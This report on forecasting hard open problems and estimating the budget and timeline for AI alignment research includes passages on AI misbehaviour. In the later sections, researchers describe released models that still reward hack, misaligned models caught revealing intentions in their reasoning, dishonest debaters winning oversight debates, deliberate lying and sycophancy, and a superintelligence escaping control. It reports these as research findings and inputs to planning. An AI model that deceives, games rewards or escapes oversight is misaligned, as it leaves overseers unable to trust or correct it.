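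The Riemann forecast was off by 33 years. With a constant hazard rate, a median 34 years away implies about a 2 percent chance of a proof in the first year. An error that large would be serious if it were typical, but this is one case, and the Navier-Stokes miss adds little evidence because both solutions had the same cause. The crowd also forecast dates for problems that remain open, including September 2072 for P versus NP, and its record can't be scored fairly until those are resolved.

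Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved moved towards the right date, but slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Metaculus still put the proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, gives the central estimate as 2035 days before the announcement. Many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so Mowshowitz thinks their real opinion was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Experts did no better, and Häggström reports that the leading mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before.

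In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters predict when an AI working alone will settle one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2033. By June 2026, three months before the Navier-Stokes result, it had moved in the wrong direction, to December 2035, and the probability given to a date before 2030 had fallen from 39 to 27 percent. Only 17 people were forecasting, so one or two of them could have caused the change.

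The crowd did better on two questions other than the date, getting both right, though neither was very difficult. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, it gave a 92 percent chance that the hypothesis would turn out true if anyone proved or disproved it this century. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa, it gave only a 1 percent chance that AI would solve a prize problem before July 2025.

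Mowshowitz reports that, after the proof, a real-money market on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent in a week. He thinks the old price was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

### When "solved" means "awarded"

Some of these forecasts can be scored as excellent or terrible depending on what counts as a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require at least two years since publication and general acceptance of the result by mathematicians. The institute therefore can't award a prize for either solution before late 2028. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* records that in November 2026 the institute still listed both problems as "active", although it had called Navier-Stokes "apparently" settled. OpenAI has said it will not seek the prize, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium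 Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

The score of the largest expert survey on the question depends on this distinction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from a standing group of 339 experts (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 of them for the chance that AI would solve a prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median answers were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. If the announcement of a correct proof counts, the 2027 forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. If the institute has to declare the problem solved, the answer for 2027 will be no and the score will be 0.01.

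Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster with a strong record, used the prize institute's definition. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he read the prize rules, saw the two-year delay and gave a probability of only 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030. He answered the question asked skilfully, but a planner who took the 2 percent as a forecast of when the mathematics would be ready would have been badly misled.

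Prediction markets have similar problems. A market copied on Solflare's page *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed a 3 percent chance of an award before 2027. Its terms generally required a positive proof rather than a counterexample, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules allow either for Navier-Stokes, where OpenAI proved that the equations can break down.

### Answers that change with the wording

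Small differences in a question can change the forecast. In July 2025 Manifold had two nearly identical markets by the same author, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*. One offered ranges of years up to 2050 and gave a 31 percent chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029. The other offered ranges up to 2100 and gave a 55 percent chance for the same period. Light trading may explain part of the gap.

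Researchers can measure how a question's wording affects forecasts by assigning different wordings at random. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The median dates were 2047 and 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. A single wording would have hidden this 69-year inconsistency, though the comparison could not show which answer was better. An estimator who can't afford a large survey can at least ask the same people for both the date of a solution and the chance of one by a fixed year, and send inconsistent answers back to them for revision.

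### Experts with a stake in the answer

The people who know most about a problem often depend on it for money or reputation. Fusion officials asking for budgets gave dates that were decades too early. In AI, however, forecasters with a stake in the field have recently been more accurate than neutral ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

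The prize problems fit this pattern. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year or a year and a half from solving one, which press reports later identified as Navier-Stokes. A rival solved it 20 months after he spoke. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had no product to promote, said AI was very far from producing anything serious about the problems.

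Ignoring experts with a stake in the outcome would therefore have made the forecast worse. Todd suggests assuming that what company leaders expect within six months will take six to 18 months. But he derived this correction from the same 18 months he was scoring, and it would have failed completely for fusion. Crowds also tend to overestimate the chance of technological events, according to a report by Hayadan, an Israeli science site, on the study of a million questions.

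A more general remedy is to weight experts by measured performance. In Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions from their field to which the organiser knows the answers, and those who give accurate and suitably wide ranges count for more. Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies, and the weighted forecasts beat equally weighted ones in most. The organiser needs test questions that resemble the real one, and these are hard to find when the real one is about a discovery nobody has made.

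### Agreement from shared sources

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks if they have all read the same things. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If ρ is 0.3, the 61 people who dated the next prize problem are worth about 3.2 independent ones, and 1,000 people would be worth only 3.3.

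LEAP asks its members to explain their answers, which shows where such overlap comes from. Members who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's statement, while those who gave low ones generally dismissed it or didn't mention it. An organiser who knows that 50 people relied on one press statement can ask how reliable it is instead of counting it 50 times. The median probability for 2030 was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent and another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

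Choosing good forecasters can help more than adding more of them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting programs with ten professionals on Metaculus. On a scale where zero means equal performance, a team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, a statistically insignificant difference from the professionals. A team of all 274 programs did worse, scoring −12.08.

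### Dates at a given budget

AI forecasters are cheap enough to make it practical to ask a question in dozens of ways. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, and that specialised AI systems now match the best people on ordinary questions. These systems can still miss unexpected events. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window and called any estimate above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

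Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the tasks on which AI systems are still unproven. A research funder needs these forecasts, such as one solution date for a budget of $100 million a year and another for $200 million. As with the fusion plans, nobody can score the forecast for a budget that was never provided.

The answers can also mislead the funder. A forecaster may expect the budget to double only if early results are good, and so give an earlier date for the larger budget even if the extra money would not speed up the work. The funder can avoid this by asking forecasters to imagine that a lottery decides the budget, so that a larger budget no longer implies good early results.

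## Cost and time estimates made so far for AI alignment

Few people have estimated what solving AI alignment would cost or when it will be solved. Most published figures are targets, rough comparisons with past projects or spending proposals, and hardly any come from pricing the work itself.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

The best-known date is July 2027, OpenAI's target in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) for solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company gave itself four years and promised a new team and 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then. The team would build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to align stronger systems. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if its evidence and arguments convinced other machine learning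 and safety researchers.

OpenAI specified a goal, a date, resources and a test of success, which few funders of open problems have done. But it did not explain why the work should take four years or need 20 percent of its computing power, and it gave no probability of success. The date is more like a target than a forecast, similar to the 1976 target for conquering cancer.

OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Leike also wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

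One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team would get four times as much computing power under the first interpretation as under the second, so even the resources behind the goal were never clearly defined.

As with the American fusion plans, the promised resources were never provided, so nobody can tell whether four years would have been enough with them. To get a usable date in 2023, an outsider also had to estimate how likely OpenAI was to keep its promise while its products competed for the same chips.

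### Estimates in years and in person-years

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop companies from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), has suggested much longer times. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, MIRI expects that people could probably solve the problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries. If they could not test their theories on much smarter systems, it thinks even three hundred years would very likely end in agreement on a wrong answer. MIRI chose these round numbers, without calculating them, to argue that the number of attempts matters more than the number of years, so a planner should not treat a hundred years as a median forecast.

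*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) is a more detailed attempt that uses reference classes. It builds on a scale of alignment's possible difficulty by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. The scale has five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. The paper estimates the person-years for the three middle marks and compares them with the work done so far on AI safety and alignment.

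| Problem | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 3,000 to 6,000 | Since 1971 |
| AI safety and alignment, still unsolved | 3,600 to 27,000 | Since 2001 |

The essay then compares how far the two finished projects had got after the same amount of work. After 3,600 person-years, around 1870, steam engineers had good safety valves and much of the science of heat, and after 27,000 they had nearly or completely finished. Over the same range of effort, rocketry had only moved from the German V-2 of 1945 to an improved American version in the early 1950s. Alignment seems less advanced than steam safety was at that stage and more advanced than rocketry, so its total difficulty probably lies between them. The essay gives a rough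 guess that 10 to 20 percent of the work is done. With its middle figure of 10,000 person-years so far, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. It assumes that superintelligence is perhaps 5 to 20 years away and concludes that the field is not on track to finish in time.

These numbers are uncertain. AI models produced the person-year figures, and their estimates of the alignment work done so far differed. Claude's were all below 13,000 person-years, while two of ChatGPT's were above 20,000. The steam figure also depends on what counts as safety work. About two-thirds of it is the work of boiler inspectors, who applied known rules. Without them, the total falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years, which alignment researchers may already have exceeded. Most of the Apollo figure is engineering and production, as was most of the Manhattan Project's budget. The guess of 10 to 20 percent is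 even less certain, because nobody knows how much of the difficulty lies in the parts that researchers have not reached.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* estimates how time and staff trade off against each other. It treats progress as proportional to the time available multiplied by roughly the square root of the number of trained researchers, equivalent to setting λ to 0.5 in the research production function. If regulation doubled the time before superintelligence arrives, the number of researchers might double too, because newcomers would have time to train, and progress would then be 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times as great. Achieving the same gain through hiring alone would take eight times as many researchers. The essay estimates that this would cost $1.6 billion a year, compared with assumed spending of $0.2 billion at the time. Doubling the time before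 superintelligence could cost AI companies $5 trillion, though this figure is a guess.

The model shows why a delay might be worth as much as hiring many more people, but no data support its use of the square root. If each promising approach needs decades of thought from the few people who understand it, new staff will start more approaches without finishing any of them much sooner, and an eightfold increase in staff will be far too small. The model also doesn't specify how much progress is enough, so it can't produce a date.

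*Given an aligned AGI, what is your point estimate*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked what aligning an artificial general intelligence would have cost in total, in dollars, across all human history. For comparison, it gave the Manhattan Project's research bill, about $786 million in 2018 prices. The person who replied gave no figure, but said that progress then depended on finding good people to do conceptual work and that a lot of money would be needed later, possibly more than the whole fortune behind the field's largest funder. Giving no figure was reasonable. The Office of Technology Assessment also refused to project genome budgets beyond five years, even though it had a price per base.

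### How many people and how much money

Any better estimate has to start from the field's current size. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted staff at each organisation he knew of. The main sources on funding are Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which covers the largest funder, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 funders. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs a separate fund called the Alignment Project.

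| Count | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, 2025 | About 600 full-time equivalents | Alignment, but also model testing, security and forecasting |
| Non-technical staff, 2025 | About 500 full-time equivalents | Policy, governance and advocacy |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and training new people |
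| All 13 funders | About $570 million in 2025, about $1.9 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety in general, with some money counted twice |
| Alignment Project | £27 million since July 2025 | Alignment research only |

The last row is the only one limited to alignment, and its funding is partly private. The funders include several governments' research bodies, charities and AI companies, among them OpenAI, which gave $7.5 million.

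McAleese's staff count is probably too low for AI safety as a whole but too high for alignment alone. He guessed most of the numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and left out people who work on safety only part of the time. He estimated that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 people combined, which readers said was too few. One reader noticed that he had raised his figures for past years each time he updated them, and inferred that the true total might be 50 to 100 percent higher. Many of the people he counted, however, test models for dangerous abilities or protect them from attack, which does not align the models.

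The money figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams. This may be a large omission, since those teams use expensive computing power as well as staff. It also means that dividing one row of the table by another does not give a reliable cost per researcher.

Funding is growing much faster than the number of researchers did. McAleese found that technical staff had increased by about 21 percent a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. The 13 funders' expected total for 2026 already exceeds the $1.6 billion a year required under the headcount model, although much of it will pay for policy, security and training. Some of the new money will also go to higher salaries and more computing power for people who already work in the field. This spending may well be useful, but it means that research will not grow in proportion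 to the budget.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant has the same limit, because it pays for a research programme with no promised result, much as a year of fusion funding does. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that works on the theory of alignment and on experiments to test it. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and Resolution receives the other $52 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. It aims to make progress towards methods that deserve more confidence, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

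### What a solution is worth and what people would pay

Estimates of how much is worth spending on AI risk far exceed current spending. In the simulations by Charles Jones discussed earlier, the optimal amount averaged slightly more than 8 percent of US GDP, according to Gilson. That is about $2.5 trillion a year, over a thousand times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. A field of several hundred researchers could not usefully spend even 1 percent of the $2.5 trillion next year.

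Other large figures describe the size of a proposed effort. Apollo cost about $200 billion in today's money, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that society could easily afford to spend as much on alignment if it needed to. This figure is a cost estimate only if there is reason to think alignment is about as hard as reaching the Moon.

In 2022 Rethink Priorities examined a large public prize for solving alignment problems. Its researcher, who spent about 16 hours on the question, gave a 70 percent chance that the contest would cost between $10 million and $2 billion. The contest might attract 175,000 hours of work if it went reasonably well, equal to about 6 percent of all the hours people had spent on AI safety by then. A $1 billion prize would therefore cost about $5,700 per hour of research, and a $100 million prize might attract as much work for a tenth of that.

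The hourly price matters less than it seems, because a sponsor who sets the right question pays only for a solution. The larger obstacle was that nobody had a question worth $1 billion whose answer judges could recognise. The Clay Mathematics Institute can tell whether someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis, but judges have no comparable way to find out whether a proposal for aligning superintelligence would work.

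### Many tests or only one

The deepest disagreement about the cost of alignment is over whether trial and error will be enough. Many researchers, especially at AI companies, expect to keep finding faults in each model and correcting them in the next. Others think that if alignment fails on the first system much smarter than people, nobody will be able to try again.

The success of language models has strengthened the case for gradual progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. Models then learned a great deal about those values from reading human text. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that developers can fail many times without disaster. He doesn't expect any single model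 to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital and improve so smoothly. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, who runs a research programme for the British government, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) is worried about alignment overall but considers most current models fairly well aligned. He leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods. In early 2024, he thought there was a 5 to 10 percent chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would cause a catastrophe by producing a misaligned model. He has since lowered that estimate to between 1 and 5 percent.

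Hubinger thinks that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the main problems. People can still check a model's work by reading a record of it, but they won't be able to once the work is too advanced for them to understand. The misaligned models that researchers have caught were easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions down in their reasoning. He worried most about training models on long tasks such as running a company, which rewards them for gathering money and influence, and he put the chance of catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 percent. Developers had done little such training when he wrote, but that may have changed, since models can now complete much longer tasks.

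Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, believes in correcting models step by step. But Transformer quotes him as saying the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman. The two camps therefore agree about much of the present evidence but disagree about how far it applies to systems nobody has built.

MIRI argues that science usually corrects its mistakes only when the evidence becomes impossible to ignore. Scholars agreed for more than a thousand years that the Sun orbited the Earth, until Galileo saw moons orbiting Jupiter through his telescope. For alignment, evidence that strong might be a superintelligence that has already escaped control. The analogy is a fair warning that a consensus can be wrong, but it holds only if weaker systems do not reveal the crucial mistake first.

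The best evidence on that assumption comes from experiments on how alignment training generalises, meaning how far its effects carry over to situations outside the training. The results are mixed. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, reviewed several of these experiments in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026. OpenAI found that training a model to behave well in some ways improved its behaviour in others. When other researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, the models began to praise dictators. The UK AI Security Institute found that training models to be more consistent could make their written reasoning harder to follow, though a lighter form of training avoided this.

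Irving thinks these effects have a common cause. Models learn from human text that certain traits tend to go together, so changing one trait changes others. This could be very good news, because a model trained to behave well where people can check might also behave well where they can't. It also means that a small mistake in training could spread. He adds that released models still reward hack, meaning they cheat to get a high score, even though companies have tried hard to stop it. It therefore seems risky to rely on trial and error to remove hidden faults when it has not removed one that everyone can see.

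Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but he would not depend on it, because all the evidence comes from models that are below human level in many ways. In an earlier project at Google DeepMind, he helped train a model to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team then taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems.

He takes a position between the two camps. He says researchers don't get exactly one attempt, because current models provide some evidence, but that behaviour could change suddenly once models pass human ability. He wants to look for such changes in advance, using mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce problems expected later. One such problem has already appeared in an experiment where people debated physics questions in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Researchers hoped the honest side would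 usually win, but dishonest debaters discovered they could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The same could happen if AI systems debated each other to help people supervise them, and nobody has a good solution.

This example gives some support to each side. Researchers didn't need to build a superintelligence to find a flaw in a method for supervising one, so the decisive test can be partly rehearsed. However, they have known about the flaw for years and still haven't solved it, which is a reason to expect the hard part to be slow.

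The dispute changes what an estimate should include. If the work is incremental, planners can extrapolate from the cost of past repairs, and industries such as aviation, which became safe by fixing one fault after another, are a sensible reference class. If there is one decisive test, planners can use those records to estimate the cost of only the work that people can check, and they need a separate probability that the finished methods will work on a system smarter than their designers. More money and time can raise that probability only as far as the available tests allow, just as pursuing more routes to the atomic bomb could not remove an obstacle that all of them shared.

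A low cost estimate therefore doesn't imply a high chance of success. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that companies could fail even at an easy version of the problem, either through carelessness or because methods that work on today's models stop working on superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, thinks the outcome depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer, he has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with international cooperation and large investments in safety. Funders need conditional forecasts of this kind, but this one doesn't include a budget.

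## A worked budget and timeline estimate for alignment research

A conditional forecast for alignment has to state a goal, a budget and a deadline. The estimates below do this for one narrow goal and one broad one. Many of the inputs are assumptions, so the results illustrate the methods and are not forecasts.

The narrow goal is one AI model that knowingly states something false in fewer than 1 percent of conversations that pressure it to, measured on tests not used in its training. The broad goal is justified confidence that a system more capable than its overseers will do what they intend.

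| Goal | Countable units | Method already works in part | Clear test of success | Steps can run in parallel | Can try again after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, at great cost |
| Fusion power | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, after years |
| Cure for cancer | Partly | For some cancers | Partly | Yes | Yes |
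| Narrow alignment goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad alignment goal | No | Unclear | No | Partly | Disputed |

The narrow goal resembles the genome project, since a planner can count training runs and test conversations and price each one. The broad goal is harder to estimate than fusion because there is no agreed test for a system whose work people can't fully check, whereas everyone would recognise a fusion plant that sells electricity.

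### A budget for the narrow goal

A funder needs an exact pass mark before pricing the work. Suppose a model passes if it lies in no more than 12 of 2,000 test conversations. A model that lies in 1 percent of conversations would pass about 4 percent of the time, while one that lies in 0.5 percent would pass about 79 percent of the time.

Two prices come from the experiment by Chen and colleagues: $150 an hour for a researcher ($300,000 for a 2,000-hour year) and $960 for a two-day run by five AI agents. The other prices and all the quantities are assumptions for a one-year programme.

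| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 5 people × $300,000 | $1.50 million |
| Independent test designers | 2 people × $300,000 | $0.60 million |
| AI research agents | 20 runs × $960 | $0.02 million |
| Training small models | 3,000 methods × half an hour × $3 an hour | Under $0.01 million |
| Training and auditing the full-size model | 150 candidates × $20,000 | $3.00 million |
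| People checking conversations | 5 rounds × 2,000 × $75 | $0.75 million |
| Administration | 10% of the above | $0.59 million |
| Total | | $6.5 million |

The budget pays for independent test designers because Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise.

Research-stage estimates for pioneer industrial plants averaged about half the final cost, so a similar overrun would raise the $6.5 million to about $13 million. If the programme instead overran by the average for the worst 18 percent of IT projects, it would cost about $35 million.

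Two assumptions affect the total more than the choice of uplift does. If each full-size candidate cost $200,000 instead of $20,000, the total would be $36 million before any uplift. If the target were one lie in 10,000 conversations instead of one in 100, each test would need about a hundred times as many conversations, and checking them by hand would cost $75 million. An automatic grader would be cheaper, but someone would have to measure its error rate.

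An uplift doesn't cover the chance that the programme misses its target. Chen and colleagues judged each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's starting score and a perfect score. If a model initially lies in 40 percent of conversations, a method that closes 60 percent of the gap still leaves it lying in 16 percent. Getting below 1 percent means closing more than 97.5 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last after heavy further training on other tasks.

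If the programme has a 60 percent chance of success and the funder repeats it until it works, the expected cost of one success is about $22 million, assuming the attempts are independent. But AI agents tend to repeat themselves. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed against sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A second programme run the same way might therefore fail for the same reason. The funder could pay for different approaches instead. When the agents had to propose novel methods, they scored at least as well on the benchmarks.

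The narrow goal would cost $13 million, which is large for a programme in this field. According to OpenAI, the Alignment Project typically gives £50,000 to £1 million per project, sometimes with computing provided separately. The programme would cost about ten times the largest of these grants.

### A cost range for the broad goal

The broad goal has no unit price, so the estimate has to start from what people have already spent without success. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* used a middle figure of 10,000 person-years of work so far. At an assumed $200,000 each, that is $2 billion. It seems to be the right order of magnitude, since one large donor adviser, Longview Philanthropy, has directed $266 million to reducing AI risk since 2018, according to Manifund. The other inputs are:

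- future spending of $1 billion a year from the start of 2027, in constant dollars
- a lowest plausible difficulty of $100 million
- a highest plausible difficulty of $200 billion, about the cost of Apollo in today's money
- a 20 percent chance, before any work began, that the problem was impossible or would cost more than the upper bound

In Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model, the chance that a solvable problem is solved within the next t years is

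ln((2 + t)/2) / ln(200/2).

After ten years, total spending would be $12 billion, and the chance of a solution would be 39 percent if the problem is solvable. Allowing for the possibility that it is not solvable lowers the chance to 28 percent, because the failure to solve it so far has raised the probability that it is impossible from 20 to 29 percent. The next table gives the chance of a solution by the end of 2036 for other upper bounds and other initial probabilities of impossibility.

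| Highest plausible difficulty | Median total cost if solvable | Never impossible | 20% impossible | 50% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $6 billion | 78% | 49% | 24% |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | 39% | 28% | 15% |
| $2 trillion | $63 billion | 26% | 19% | 11% |

The results run from 11 to 78 percent, and no evidence about alignment itself picks out one row.

The formula from Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving needs no upper bound. Here each trial is a 1 percent increase in the total effort ever spent. Technical staff numbers have grown by about 21 percent a year, and if total effort grew at the same rate, each past year contained about 19 trials. Spending another $10 billion would raise the total to six times its current level, adding 180 trials.

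The estimator still has to choose a first-trial probability. At 1 in 300, the chance of success reaches 50% once effort has grown about 20-fold from the start date, and at 1 in 700, it reaches 50% after about 1,000-fold growth. The start date could be 2001 (the first year in the person-year count), 2012 (when deep learning took off), or 2022 (when chatbots based on large language models came into wide use).

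| Start of the count | Failed trials so far | Chance by end of 2036, starting from 1 in 300 | Starting from 1 in 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 498 | 18% | 13% |
| 2012 | 287 | 23% | 15% |
| 2022 | 96 | 31% | 18% |

Most of these figures are lower than the log-uniform model's 28 percent because past failure lowers the chance of success in the next trial in Davidson's formula, but raises the chance of success in the next doubling in the log-uniform model. A later start date gives a higher chance because it discards earlier failures. Discarding them is reasonable if work done before language models existed is weak evidence of how hard they are to align.

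### Adding the deadline

A solution is useful only if it comes before the AI system it is meant for. Let aₜ be the probability that AI reaches the chosen level in year t, and Sₜ the probability that a solution exists by then. If the two dates are independent, the chance that the solution comes first is the sum over all years:

a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + a₃S₃ + …

Recent forecasts of the arrival date differ by decades. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The early distribution below assigns a 50 percent probability to 2027, and its later dates are assumptions.

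The late distribution comes from a survey in April and May, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Together, these forecasts divide the future into five periods with a 20 percent chance each. The table uses one date near the middle of each of the four periods before 2100.

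The forecasts also describe different systems. The experts' definition requires AI to beat 90 percent of professionals at most tasks, while Lifland and colleagues' requires it to beat the best experts at virtually all of them. The experts expect the easier milestone much later than Lifland and colleagues expect the harder one, so they disagree by more than the gap between their dates.

| Distribution | Arrival | Probability | Chance a solution exists by then | Product |
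|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2027 | 50% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| | 2028 | 20% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| | 2029 | 10% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| | 2032, for 2030 and later | 20% | 20.3% | 4.1% |
| | **Total** | | | **9%** |
| Late | 2033 | 20% | 22% | 4.4% |
| | 2045 | 20% | 36% | 7.2% |
| | 2058 | 20% | 43% | 8.7% |
| | 2082 | 20% | 52% | 10.3% |
| | 2100 or later, or never | 20% | 56% | 11.1% |
| | **Total** | | | **42%** |

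The fourth column uses the log-uniform model with the inputs listed earlier and places each arrival in the middle of its year. The last row counts only solutions found by 2100.

*Safety timelines*, an older calculation of this kind, used a much simpler distribution for the solution date, a normal distribution with a median of 2037 and a standard deviation of ten years, and compared it with a Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence. The median came from a few people at a gathering of fourteen. The distribution gave about a 16 percent chance of a solution before 2027, which has to be removed now that those years have passed. The next table compares the corrected distribution, and Davidson's formula with a 2012 start and a first-trial probability of 1 in 700, with the same two arrival distributions.

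| Belief about the solution date | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform cost | 9% | 42% |
| Davidson's formula | 5% | 21% |
| Normal distribution, median 2037 | 6% | 80% |

The three beliefs give similar answers if AI arrives early, because a solution within a year or two is unlikely under all three. If AI arrives late, the answer depends mostly on whether the estimator allows for the possibility that the problem is very hard. Under the normal distribution, a solution is almost certain by 2060, and nothing in the record of open problems supports that.

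### When AI speeds up both sides

These totals treat the two dates as independent, but AI that helps developers build stronger systems can also help with alignment research. The gap between the dates depends on which kind of work speeds up more.

Suppose the AI in question is six years away at the old pace, which gives a 21 percent chance that a solution comes first. If AI then doubles the speed of capability research but does nothing for alignment, only three years remain and the chance falls to 14 percent. If alignment research also doubles in speed, the chance returns to 21 percent, and if it triples, the chance rises to 26 percent.

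The early distribution already allows for faster capability research. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report on Anthropic that AI is speeding up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7. If alignment research everywhere sped up by the same factor from the start of 2027, the 9 percent chance would rise to 12 percent. A tenfold speedup would raise it to 31 percent.

Alignment research as a whole looks unlikely to speed up tenfold in the near future, because the parts that AI can't yet speed up would hold back the rest. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a worse possibility. If AI is much worse at safety questions whose answers are hard to verify, it may not be able to take over both AI research and continuing safety work until it is already speeding up the rest of AI research enormously. Researchers would then have very little time left to use its help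 on the hardest questions.

### The inputs that matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 42% |
| Highest plausible difficulty of $20 billion | 16% | 59% |
| Highest plausible difficulty of $2 trillion | 6% | 29% |
| No chance that the problem is impossible | 12% | 59% |
| 50% initial chance that it is impossible | 5% | 22% |
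| Spending of $2 billion a year | 14% | 52% |
| The next $2 billion certain not to be enough | 2% | 37% |
| Alignment research ten times as fast | 31% | 67% |

The arrival date makes the largest difference, but a funder can't measure it, and forecasts of it are unstable. In August one contributor to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030. Less than three months later, the same group expected a stronger milestone, AI that can replace a company's best human researchers, in 2027. The acceleration that METR's report implied for November had less than a 4 percent chance under even the group's most aggressive August model. A funder should therefore recalculate whenever the forecasts change, and choose projects that are worth having under both distributions.

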